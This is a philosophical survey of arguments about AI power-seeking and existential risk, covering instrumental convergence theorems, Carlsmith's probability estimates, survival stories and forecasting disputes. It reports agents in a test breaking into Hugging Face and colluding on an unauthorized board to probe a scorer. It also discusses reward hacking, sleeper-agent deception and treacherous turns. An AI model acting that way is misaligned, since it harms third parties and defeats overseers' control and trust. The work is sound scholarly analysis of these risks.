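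## Whether a superintelligence would seek power

The social collapse Kasirzadeh describes could happen without any machine trying to take control. Bostrom and Carlsmith, by contrast, predict that a capable machine with the wrong goal would try to gain power over people. They base this largely on Bostrom's two theses, orthogonality (intelligence can go with almost any final goal) and instrumental convergence (almost any final goal gives a machine reason to seek the same means). The main technical dispute among philosophers is whether those theses are true in a form strong enough to support the prediction.

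### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the argument to two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true.

They say that superintelligence in the first premise means general intelligence of the human kind, but more of it. In the second, intelligence means skill at finding the means to a given goal, which they call instrumental intelligence. They think both premises are true when read this way, but that the conclusion then doesn't follow.

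Müller and Cannon argue that using one sense of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. People have general intelligence, and they can reflect on their goals and change them for moral reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life, and a superintelligence with general intelligence should also be able to reconsider its goals. A purely instrumental intelligence may be no threat. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but knows nothing about the rest of the world. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could work this out would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

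In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the instrumental sense is enough for both premises. Understanding people, stepping outside a game and even reflecting on goals can all help a machine achieve the goal it already has. The machine could consider whether killing everyone is bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would conclude that killing everyone is not bad in itself. It could also consider whether another goal would be better, but it would have to use its present goal to decide. A paperclip maximizer considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would pick whichever goal leads to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep the one it has.

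Häggström allows for exceptions. In his example, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maximizer adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximizer would rewrite its own goal because doing so would leave more paperclips than refusing.

A machine can be out of human control without being able to revise its final goals on moral grounds. This answers the charge that the argument relies on two senses of intelligence, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would never revise its final goals. Häggström leaves some questions open in case moral realism is true, meaning there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's goals. If knowing those facts would move any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on them, as a Kantian might hope, the paperclip maximizer would soon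 change its goal.

Bales and colleagues give a simpler reply. They see little reason to think machines would be different from the people in history who threatened large parts of humanity without going through the self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect of a general intelligence. This would seem to me the better answer if people who did terrible things had typically been as far above us in moral understanding as a superintelligence might be.

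Those people had only ordinary human understanding, so their example shows that general intelligence at our level is compatible with terrible goals, but not whether higher levels are too.

### Desires drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could want anything. He then asks what anyone could predict about such a machine, which he calls Sia, if its desires were drawn at random from all possible ones.

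Gallow first separates two claims that Bostrom conflates. The first is that more resources, better technology and so on would be useful to Sia, a hypothetical superintelligence. The second is that it would be rational for Sia to pursue them. The second doesn't follow from the first, because pursuing something useful can mean giving up something more valuable. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

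Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points to a related gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. An obvious answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some alternative would, but the result then depends on which alternative is chosen. Buying more steel may produce more paperclips than doing nothing but fewer than running a factory that already has plenty of steel.

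Gallow draws Sia's desires at random, without favouring any outcome over another, and how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants the rest. The outcomes include Sia's own actions, so it can care about how it gets something as well as what it gets. On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two, however complicated their consequences.

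If Sia has three or more acts to choose from and the desires follow a normal distribution, Sia is slightly more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. The expected value of an act with many possible results is an average over all of them, so it tends to be middling and is seldom the highest. In one of Gallow's examples, the probabilities of choosing the three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He doubts that this bias makes Sia more likely to eliminate humanity, since the result of trying would depend on how people fought back.

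### A worked decision

Gallow finds two further biases when Sia makes a series of choices. In his example, Sia can keep its present desires or change them. If it keeps them, it will later choose between prizes A and B. If it changes them, its new desires will make it choose A. That leaves three possible results. If the value of each is an independent draw from the same distribution, and there are no ties, all six rankings are equally likely:

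| Best result | Second | Worst | Sia's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, get A | Keep, get B | Change, get A | Keep |
| Keep, get A | Change, get A | Keep, get B | Keep |
| Keep, get B | Keep, get A | Change, get A | Keep |
| Keep, get B | Change, get A | Keep, get A | Keep |
| Change, get A | Keep, get A | Keep, get B | Change |
| Change, get A | Keep, get B | Keep, get A | Change |

Sia keeps its desires in four of the six cases because keeping them gives it the better of two results. Gallow therefore finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But in this example, a third of randomly chosen machines would give up their desires without outside pressure.

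The same reasoning produces a bias towards keeping options open. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one tomorrow. If there are *n* prizes, the first is the best with probability 1/*n*, so Sia waits on the first day with probability 1 − 1/*n*. That is 90 per cent with ten prizes and 99 per cent with a hundred.

This bias is strong, but it isn't towards survival or power. Gallow imagines offering Sia repeated rounds of Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play with a one-in-six chance of dying. Because Sia gets to choose again if it plays and survives, a randomly chosen Sia is more likely to play the first round than to take the safe option. Killing everyone might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents force it to make decisions.

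Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Suppose Sia has a thousand possible plans, and one, which involves exterminating humanity, is ten times as likely as each of the others. Sia would still choose it only about 1 per cent of the time. He concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that taking power is a step in a large share of Sia's plans, as waiting is in the prize game. That might be true, but it depends on facts about the world, so decision theory alone can't establish it. Bales and colleagues question the assumption that Sia's goals are drawn at random. They argue that developers' intentions, training data and technical limits all constrain the goals that AI systems acquire, so we should ask whether power would serve those goals. This objection applies to Bostrom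 as much as to Gallow, because both reason about what a machine would do when we know almost nothing about its goals.

### When more power is always better

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend part of Bostrom's thesis. He defines an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. He then proves that if one position offers the whole range that another does and extends beyond it in every direction, practically any agent that maximizes expected value will choose the position with the larger range.

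For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes, which a machine values at 1, 0.4 and 0. In a weak position it can give any one outcome a 50 per cent chance, with 25 per cent for each of the others. In a strong position it can give any one outcome an 80 per cent chance, with 10 per cent for each of the others. The machine's expected value is 0.6 in the weak position and 0.84 in the strong one. It would accept a 28 per cent risk of the worst outcome to get the strong position, since 0.72 × 0.84 is slightly more than 0.6. Any machine that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes would prefer the strong position, whichever outcome it valued most.

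Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates other items on Bostrom's list. A machine that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, so survival rarely removes an option. Free information doesn't remove options either, because a machine can ignore it. This point is closely related to a theorem that I. J. Good published in the 1960s.

However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no definition of power that works as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Even having more options may not make a choice more attractive. In one of his examples, a machine can accept a single gamble or choose between two others. The single gamble is better than both if the machine prefers one outcome to another, and worse than both if its preference is reversed. A machine with random preferences is therefore equally likely to accept the single gamble or to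 choose between the other two.

Tarsney's theorem is compatible with Gallow's results because they rest on different assumptions about what a machine can care about. In the example above, both positions lead to the same three outcomes. Gallow treats making a million paperclips after seizing power as a different outcome from making them without seizing power, and Sia might prefer the second. So part of the dispute is about whether machines will care how they get their results. Developers who reward only results may be more likely to get machines that don't care how they achieve them.

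Tarsney adds that his thesis is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have every option that a weaker agent has. The thesis therefore applies better to Bostrom's picture of one machine far ahead of everyone else than to a world of many competing systems.

### What the theorems fail to show

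Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that the case for existential risk needs a much stronger claim than its defenders usually argue for. This claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that many intelligent agents would pursue enough power to disempower everyone. Money is useful for most people's goals, and most people try to earn some, but few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Almost nobody wants permanent control over humanity. Similarly, a machine might find power useful, and sometimes pursue it, without going that far.

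Misalignment alone doesn't establish this claim. A machine that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, it would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or value something else enough to disempower them anyway.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that machines would seek power. Most of their theorems build on one that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Turner and colleagues show that if those rewards are shuffled among the states, then under most shuffles the agent does at least as well by moving to where it has more options. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, so under most shuffles it has reason to avoid it. In a simple case, a patient agent can shut down or settle in any of three other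 states. If the four rewards are all different, shutdown has the highest in only a quarter of the shuffles.

The first of Thorstad's three objections is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but Thorstad says they give little argument for this.

His second objection is that the problem might be easy to fix. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and three are outside it, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 80 per cent of the shuffles. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there and stay, which would give developers a way to make them safe. But if they wouldn't go, because the states in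 Dreamland are all much alike, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

Finally, Thorstad points out that an agent acts on the rewards it has. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, even if it would have acted differently with its rewards shuffled. The theorem is relevant only if training could easily have given the agent one of those shuffled sets of rewards instead.

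Tarsney, answering an earlier version of the paper, gives a partial reply. In his account, the argument for danger is that if there is a default tendency to seek power, developers can't be extremely confident before release that they have trained it out. This argument doesn't assume that developers choose goals at random, so the theorems' artificial shuffling is less of a problem for it. But it does depend on how hard alignment is, which Tarsney says is unclear.

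### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. This is an objection to goal preservation, the part of Bostrom's thesis that does best in Gallow's analysis. Someone who plans to run a marathon but doesn't train is failing to take the means to her end. If she stops wanting to run it, she no longer has that end, so she isn't failing to take the means to it. She can therefore pursue the goal properly for as long as she has it, and then drop it, without being instrumentally irrational at any point.

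Häggström's earlier account of the paperclip maximizer suggests why a machine would keep its goal. The maximizer decides whether to change its goal while it still has the old one. It judges this change by its consequences, as it does every other act, so if it expects to make a thousand paperclips by keeping the goal and ten by changing it, it will reject the change.

Which side is right depends on what instrumental rationality requires. If it requires only that an agent either take the means to its ends or give up the ends, Southan and colleagues are right. If it requires maximizing expected value by the agent's present goals, a foreseeable change of goal is usually a mistake. Much of the technical literature assumes the second view. Tarsney assumes it too, but he is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent must behave this way. The timing problem also doesn't affect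 the other items on Bostrom's list, since a machine that might later drop its goal can still seek resources in the meantime.

### Language agents

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents, a newer kind of AI system, make catastrophe less likely. A language agent is a program built around a language model. As Tarsney describes it, a person gives the agent an objective in ordinary words, the model makes a plan, and the program carries it out, updating it as results come in. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such agents are easier to align than agents that learn their goals from rewards alone, partly because language models understand a good deal about morality and what people mean.

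Thorstad supports them with a small test. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to find a cure for cancer. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

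The test shows that the model understood the problem with Russell's plan, but it is weak evidence about what a capable agent would do, because an agent can know what people want without being motivated by it. Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to say so, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The contrast between language agents and agents trained by reward has also become less clear since 2023, because companies now train language models heavily with rewards. An agent that receives its instructions in plain English can still have learned habits in training that are not in those instructions.

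### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

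This is a problem for anyone who expects language agents to stay within bounds because they understand what humans want. It is also closer to Thorstad's bank robbery than to earning a salary, since the agents gained access in a way that harmed another party. But it is far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because METR's conclusion about the motive does not suggest that the agents wanted control over people, or any access beyond what might help them with the test.

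It is also weak evidence for instrumental convergence, because these agents were all taking a test and their behaviour can't show what agents with other goals would do. Another explanation is that training rewarded high scores and the agents learned to pursue whatever produces them. Much simpler systems do this without seeking power. Thorstad describes one that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

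The two explanations can both be true. Training might give an agent an unintended goal, such as a high score, and ordinary planning might then lead it to seek access as a means. They differ over how general the behaviour should be, and researchers could test this in a closed simulation:

| Situation | If agents seek access because it is useful | If agents have learned to chase scores |
|---|---|---|
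| No scorer, but more access would help with the task | They seek access | They mostly don't |
| A scorer, but more access would help with neither the score nor the task | They don't seek access | Some still investigate the scorer |
| Many unrelated goals, all served by more access | They seek access whatever the goal | They seek it mainly when the task resembles their training |

The last situation is the most direct test of instrumental convergence. If agents with unrelated goals all sought access when it was useful and stopped when it wasn't, that would support Bostrom's thesis much more strongly than any theorem has. If they stopped seeking access once the scorer was removed, developers would have a narrower problem, which they might fix by changing what they reward.

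Neither result would show how far the agents would go. To test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, researchers would also have to vary how much gaining access harms others. Thorstad's comparison with people suggests that agents would stop as the harm grew, while a paperclip maximizer would stop only when the access was no longer worth having. Agents that recognised the simulation might behave better than usual because they knew researchers were watching, or worse because they knew nobody would get hurt.

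## How much weight speculative arguments and probability estimates can bear

Researchers can test whether today's AI agents seek access they don't need, but not whether humanity will one day lose control of its future. Any estimate of how likely that is therefore depends on guesses. Philosophers who accept many of the same premises disagree about how much such an estimate is worth and which side has to defend its guesses.

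### Carlsmith's six numbers

In 2021 Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of his six premises. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---:|---:|
| People can build capable, planning AI systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
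| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. His revision to more than 10 per cent in May 2022 need not reflect a big change of mind, since raising his two 40 per cent figures to 57 per cent would be enough to produce it.

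His estimate for the third premise is low because he thinks that training systems hard against visible power-seeking might remove most of it, and that a system that fakes good behaviour needs a particular set of incentives and has to go unnoticed. His estimate for the fifth is low because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the end of human control. Companies recall products and governments restrict technologies after accidents, and he expects some of that here.

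Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He gives them because a phrase like "significant risk" can mean almost anything, and numbers let people find out where they disagree. For example, someone who thinks the AI agents of 2026 have already confirmed the first two premises, and who accepts his estimates for the rest, should put the risk at just under 10 per cent.

### Four ways to survive

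Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They take a simple argument for doom, that AI will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, and look for ways in which one of its two premises could fail. They find four:

1. Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
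2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
3. Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
4. Oversight: some powerful AI does have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Cappelen and colleagues define survival as humanity avoiding extinction, near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful control over people's own lives for a few thousand years. They raise difficulties for each survival story. Thorstad's case against runaway growth gives the first some support, but they argue that large numbers of human-level systems could still threaten survival. A ban would have to hold among rivals who each gain by breaking it. Alignment requires only that a machine be indifferent to us, for instance because it cares only about mathematics, but such a machine might still compete with us for resources. If it left for space without harming anyone,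 the laboratories would build another.

Oversight is hard to sustain over very long periods because small risks add up. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 5 per cent chance of lasting three thousand.

To estimate the probability of doom, they multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Here are two of their examples:

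| Story | Moderate optimist: succeeds | Fails | Alignment fan: succeeds | Fails |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Technical plateau | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 50% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Oversight | 50% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Doom | | 6.25% | | 21.6% |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the moderate optimist gave each story 60 per cent, the probability of doom would fall to 2.6 per cent, and at 40 per cent each it would rise to 13 per cent. Few people could say why they believe 40 rather than 60, yet the resulting probabilities of doom differ fivefold. At the extremes, 90 per cent for each story makes the probability of doom one in ten thousand, and 10 per cent makes it about 66 per cent. The extreme optimist therefore considers survival only about three times likelier than the pessimist does. Cappelen and colleagues give this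 figure as 6,561, which is actually the ratio between the two probabilities of doom.

"AI Survival Stories" considers four ways humanity might survive: a technical plateau in AI progress, a cultural plateau brought about by bans on AI research, alignment, and oversight. It concludes that the risk of doom is at least 5 per cent, because each story faces difficulties that make it unreasonable to give all four a 90 per cent chance. It also argues that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance must still give alignment and oversight together at least 75 per cent to keep the risk from exceeding 5 per cent. This is a useful check on casual optimism, but the calculation assumes that there are no other ways to survive. The paper allows readers to add others, and a catch-all story with a 50 per cent chance of success if the other four fail would halve every estimate of doom.

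### How the question shapes the answer

Suppose a cautious person with no firm views answers "30 per cent" to every question. On Carlsmith's list, this gives a 0.3<sup>6</sup>, or 0.07 per cent, chance of disaster. On the list of survival stories, each story has a 70 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that all four fail is 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 24 per cent. The two lists cover different periods and somewhat different disasters, but this person's answers don't reflect that. The second figure is more than 300 times the first because Carlsmith's questions are about how things could go wrong and the survival stories are about how they could go right.

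Carlsmith acknowledges that splitting his argument into several premises could make his estimate too low, for three reasons. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so every extra premise tends to lower the final figure. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. And the conclusion could be true even if some premises are false. He replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, which would make an estimate too high. He offers shorter and more positively worded versions in an appendix, but he kept his probabilities consistent across them, so they don't show what probabilities a new reader would give.

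In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland thinks Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and not just how it could avoid one catastrophe. If reaching that state takes five successes, each with an 80 per cent chance given the others, humanity has only about a one in three chance of getting there. Listing the steps that lead to catastrophe can make the risk look too low, but Lifland's framing can make it look too high, since anyone can lengthen the list of things that must go right.

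Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports what happened when the company Good Judgment gave his premises to its superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The superforecasters put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 25 per cent, of disempowerment after that at 5 per cent, and of this being a catastrophe at 40 per cent. Their overall figure was 1 per cent. Those three numbers multiply to 0.5 per cent, and any doubt about the first three premises would lower the product further, so the overall figure is at least double what the steps imply. This can happen with group figures, because the people who worry most about one premise may worry most about all of them. Carlsmith has moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' view.

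### Noise and bias

The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Nobody has a track record of predicting what happens to a species after it builds machines more capable than itself.

In *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview with Pierson and Gibert, Thorstad explains why he prefers not to give a forecast. A forecast, he says, reflects the truth, random noise, and the biases of the forecaster's community. When the question is very hard and the community is close-knit, nearly all of the forecast is noise and bias, so listeners should almost completely ignore it, but he expects them to take it seriously anyway. Averaging a hundred independent forecasts makes the noise about ten times smaller but does not reduce a bias they all share. Carlsmith admits to a version of this worry about himself, since the people he talks to most about AI risk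 are his friends and colleagues, whom he describes as heavily selected for being concerned.

Thorstad also thinks the record of extreme warnings is poor. He says that Yudkowsky once feared that self-replicating nanotechnology would kill everyone and considered the singularity the only way out, then came to fear the singularity. Pierson replies that effective altruists warned about pandemics before COVID-19, and about AI before most people did. Thorstad answers that they predicted pandemics that could end humanity, and COVID-19 could not. He has a point, but a low-probability warning of extinction is almost impossible to test. If Carlsmith's 5 per cent were spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, humanity would have had a 99.5 per cent chance of surviving the first five, so its survival so far is almost no evidence of whether he was right.

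Thorstad also objects to what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Scientists studied asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change closely and found little risk of extinction, and effective altruists then turned to the dangers that are hardest to study. Pierson suggests that this is reasonable, since any remaining risk must lie where nobody has been able to rule it out. Thorstad agrees, but says the estimate of total risk should fall as well.

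Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, split equally among five mutually exclusive causes. If scientists rule out four, the total should fall to about 2.2 per cent, because the fifth cause becomes only slightly more likely than its original 2 per cent. Keeping the total at 10 per cent would require independent evidence about the fifth. Bostrom and Carlsmith offer arguments specific to AI, so the complaint applies only to people who would be equally worried without those arguments.

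### Who has to prove what

Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He says that by "extraordinary" he just means implausible, and that "all of the disagreement is about priors", the probabilities people assign before looking at the evidence. He and the effective altruists he talks to usually agree within an hour that there isn't much evidence either way. After that, he calls the claim crazy, they call it plausible, and neither side has further reasons to give.

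Pierson objects that someone in 1750 who predicted moon landings and the end of smallpox would have sounded absurd but been right. Thorstad compares looking for such truths to looking for a needle in a haystack, and asks how likely we are to recognize the needle if we find it. He imagines a foundation in 1930 that locks its granary during the Depression to help future people. The foundation probably would not have foreseen the Second World War, and it might well have funded eugenics, given what wealthy Americans then believed.

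Cappelen and colleagues want critics of AI risk to bear the burden of proof. They argue that critics can call any story of destruction speculative but rarely say how they expect humanity to survive, and that the critics' own stories may be just as speculative. In the published commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) calls this a refreshing reversal. In most debates, people start by assuming that humanity will survive and ask how probable a catastrophe is. In this approach, a decision-maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what could save it. Vredenburgh thinks this divides up the possibilities better and so leads to better-justified probabilities.

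Asking first how humanity might survive makes optimists say what they are relying on, but the choice of starting point is not evidence. The chances of doom and survival must add up to 100 per cent wherever one begins, so anyone whose answer depends on the order of the questions is reasoning inconsistently. A sceptic about doom also doesn't have to pick one survival story, just as you can be confident that a friend will get home tonight without knowing whether she will take the bus or a taxi. Evidence that a particular story is plausible would still help.

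### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theists

John Danaher, a legal scholar who also writes on philosophy, raises a different worry about evidence. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compares Bostrom's treacherous turn to an argument that sceptical theists make in the philosophy of religion. Atheists argue that some suffering seems to serve no purpose and so probably serves none, which counts against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that we can't infer this, because God may have reasons that human minds are too limited to grasp.

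Bostrom argues that good behaviour in tests doesn't show that a superintelligence is safe, because it might be following a long-term plan we can't understand. Danaher compares this reasoning to sceptical theism and worries about where it leads. Critics of sceptical theism say that a believer who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding has no idea whether to help, since the suffering might serve some greater good. Similarly, if a machine could pretend to be stupid, a dangerous one might already exist. In 2015, Danaher gave Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson as examples of machines that this reasoning would make suspect.

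Danaher sees two ways to take this. The conclusion may be absurd, like refusing to believe the sun will rise tomorrow, in which case Bostrom should revise the idea that led to it. Or Bostrom may be right but not worried enough, in which case people should shut down all AI research and hope they are in time. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but asks the participants to state their "modal standard", meaning how possible or probable a scenario has to be before anyone should act on it. He writes as a sympathetic critic and says that legitimate concerns about AI could easily survive his argument.

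His two options are not exhaustive, because a test can be weak evidence without being worthless. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a safe machine always passes the test. If a dangerous machine would pass one time in five, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 2 per cent. If it would pass 19 times in 20, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5 per cent. Bostrom's position resembles sceptical theism only if a dangerous machine would always pass.

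Researchers can partly test whether their methods would detect or remove hidden misbehaviour by deliberately training models to misbehave. Cappelen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and others, in which language models trained to deceive continued to do so after safety training. The result supports Bostrom's distrust of good behaviour as evidence that an AI is safe, though a model trained to deceive may not resemble one that developed deception without such training. The study also doesn't show how a far more intelligent machine would behave.

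### Acting on a small probability

People who decline to estimate the risk from AI still have to make decisions that depend on it. Suppose a safety rule would cause a million deaths by delaying new medicines, but would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people. On a simple count of lives, the rule is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.125 per cent. A legislator who refuses to estimate the risk and votes against the rule has acted as if it were lower. The superforecasters' 1 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 per cent both favour the rule, so the difference between them wouldn't affect this decision. The extreme optimist's estimate of one in ten thousand would count against the rule.

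Danaher, too, accepts that high stakes can justify action at a low probability, and he reads Bostrom as saying the same. He adds that an infinitesimal chance is not enough, but 5 or 10 per cent may be. Pierson and Gibert mention that Thorstad, if he had to give a figure, would go a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's estimate of one in six for existential risk from all causes. That would be about 0.2 per cent, which is low but not obviously low enough to ignore.

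Thorstad has a better reply about the stakes. People who count trillions of future lives usually assume that humanity will be safe once it gets through the present danger. But if the risk of extinction were 20 per cent every century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five. The extra century would be worth a great deal, but it wouldn't contain an astronomical number of lives. For the number to be astronomical, the risk must soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay down. Some expect a well-behaved superintelligence to bring this about, but Thorstad says the longest written defence of the idea he could find was a forum comment of a paragraph or two.

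Some people would rather not rely on expected values at all and appeal instead to the precautionary principle. Under a common version of this principle, governments should not wait for full proof before acting against a grave or irreversible danger. The principle suits extinction risk well because proof would come too late. But precautions have dangers of their own. A permanent ban on AI development, for example, might prevent new medicines that would have saved lives.

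Even an obvious precaution could backfire. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest using accidents and near misses to argue for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They also say that anyone hoping for a ban may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over licensing their products beforehand. Someone relying on oversight would want more emphasis on licensing. The right precaution depends on which survival story is most likely to work, so a single probability of doom or a general instruction to be careful isn't enough to choose one.

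### Which premises carry the dispute

If Thorstad is right that the disagreement is all about priors, more evidence may not help much. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025. They used several language models to break arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast into five kinds of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk they found, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

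When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones by different speakers, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent in the debate about jobs. The two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and what would cause what, and seldom about current facts. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about whether AI companions are good for people.

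Yampolskiy and the AI researcher Yann LeCun both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over how fast dangerous abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, so nobody keeps a decisive lead, and he expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation much as filters block spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require hugely complex software to run for a century without one serious bug.

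The guests of one podcast don't represent philosophers in general. For about three-quarters of the conclusions in the whole study, the language models also had to supply at least one premise that the speaker never stated, though two people checked the results for thirty speakers. But the finding fits the comparison between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. Of the last three premises, they differ most on whether trillion-dollar damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, which is also a question about recovery. His figure for that premise is eight times theirs. The last premise is different because it partly depends on how good a future run by machines could be.

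Evidence about recovery should therefore change both sides' views more than another round of estimates. The attack on Hugging Face was a small failure of the relevant kind. Carlsmith should lower his 40 per cent if developers correct such failures and the failures don't return in more capable systems, while the superforecasters should raise their 5 per cent if the failures keep returning in worse forms after each correction.

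Tests for hidden aims matter for the same reason. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) identifies a precondition that Carlsmith's premises don't isolate: some systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use. A system that couldn't tell training from use would have trouble staging a treacherous turn. Sceptics should worry more if capable systems can tell the difference and testers regularly miss aims that other researchers have planted, and pessimists should worry somewhat less if testers find nearly all of the planted aims, including in systems more capable than the ones they practised on.

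The prospects of a ban are also easier to test than they seem. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the specialized chips needed to train large models are scarce and very hard to make, so governments could monitor them. If rival states accepted inspections and complied with them for a decade, that would justify giving a cultural plateau much higher odds than it gets now, although a decade is a short test of a ban that has to last thousands of years.

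## Research centres, journals and employers

Many of the arguments about extinction and several of the best objections to them came from a few institutes that depended on a small group of donors. Two of the best-known institutes, both at Oxford, have closed. Some philosophers who studied the subject now work for the companies that build the systems they write about.

### Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with money from the technology writer and entrepreneur James Martin. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but also employed people from other fields, such as Sandberg. Its researchers wrote the report on brain emulation whose timeline Chalmers doubted, as well as *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, the organization where Carlsmith wrote his report on power-seeking, promised the institute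 up to about £13 million.

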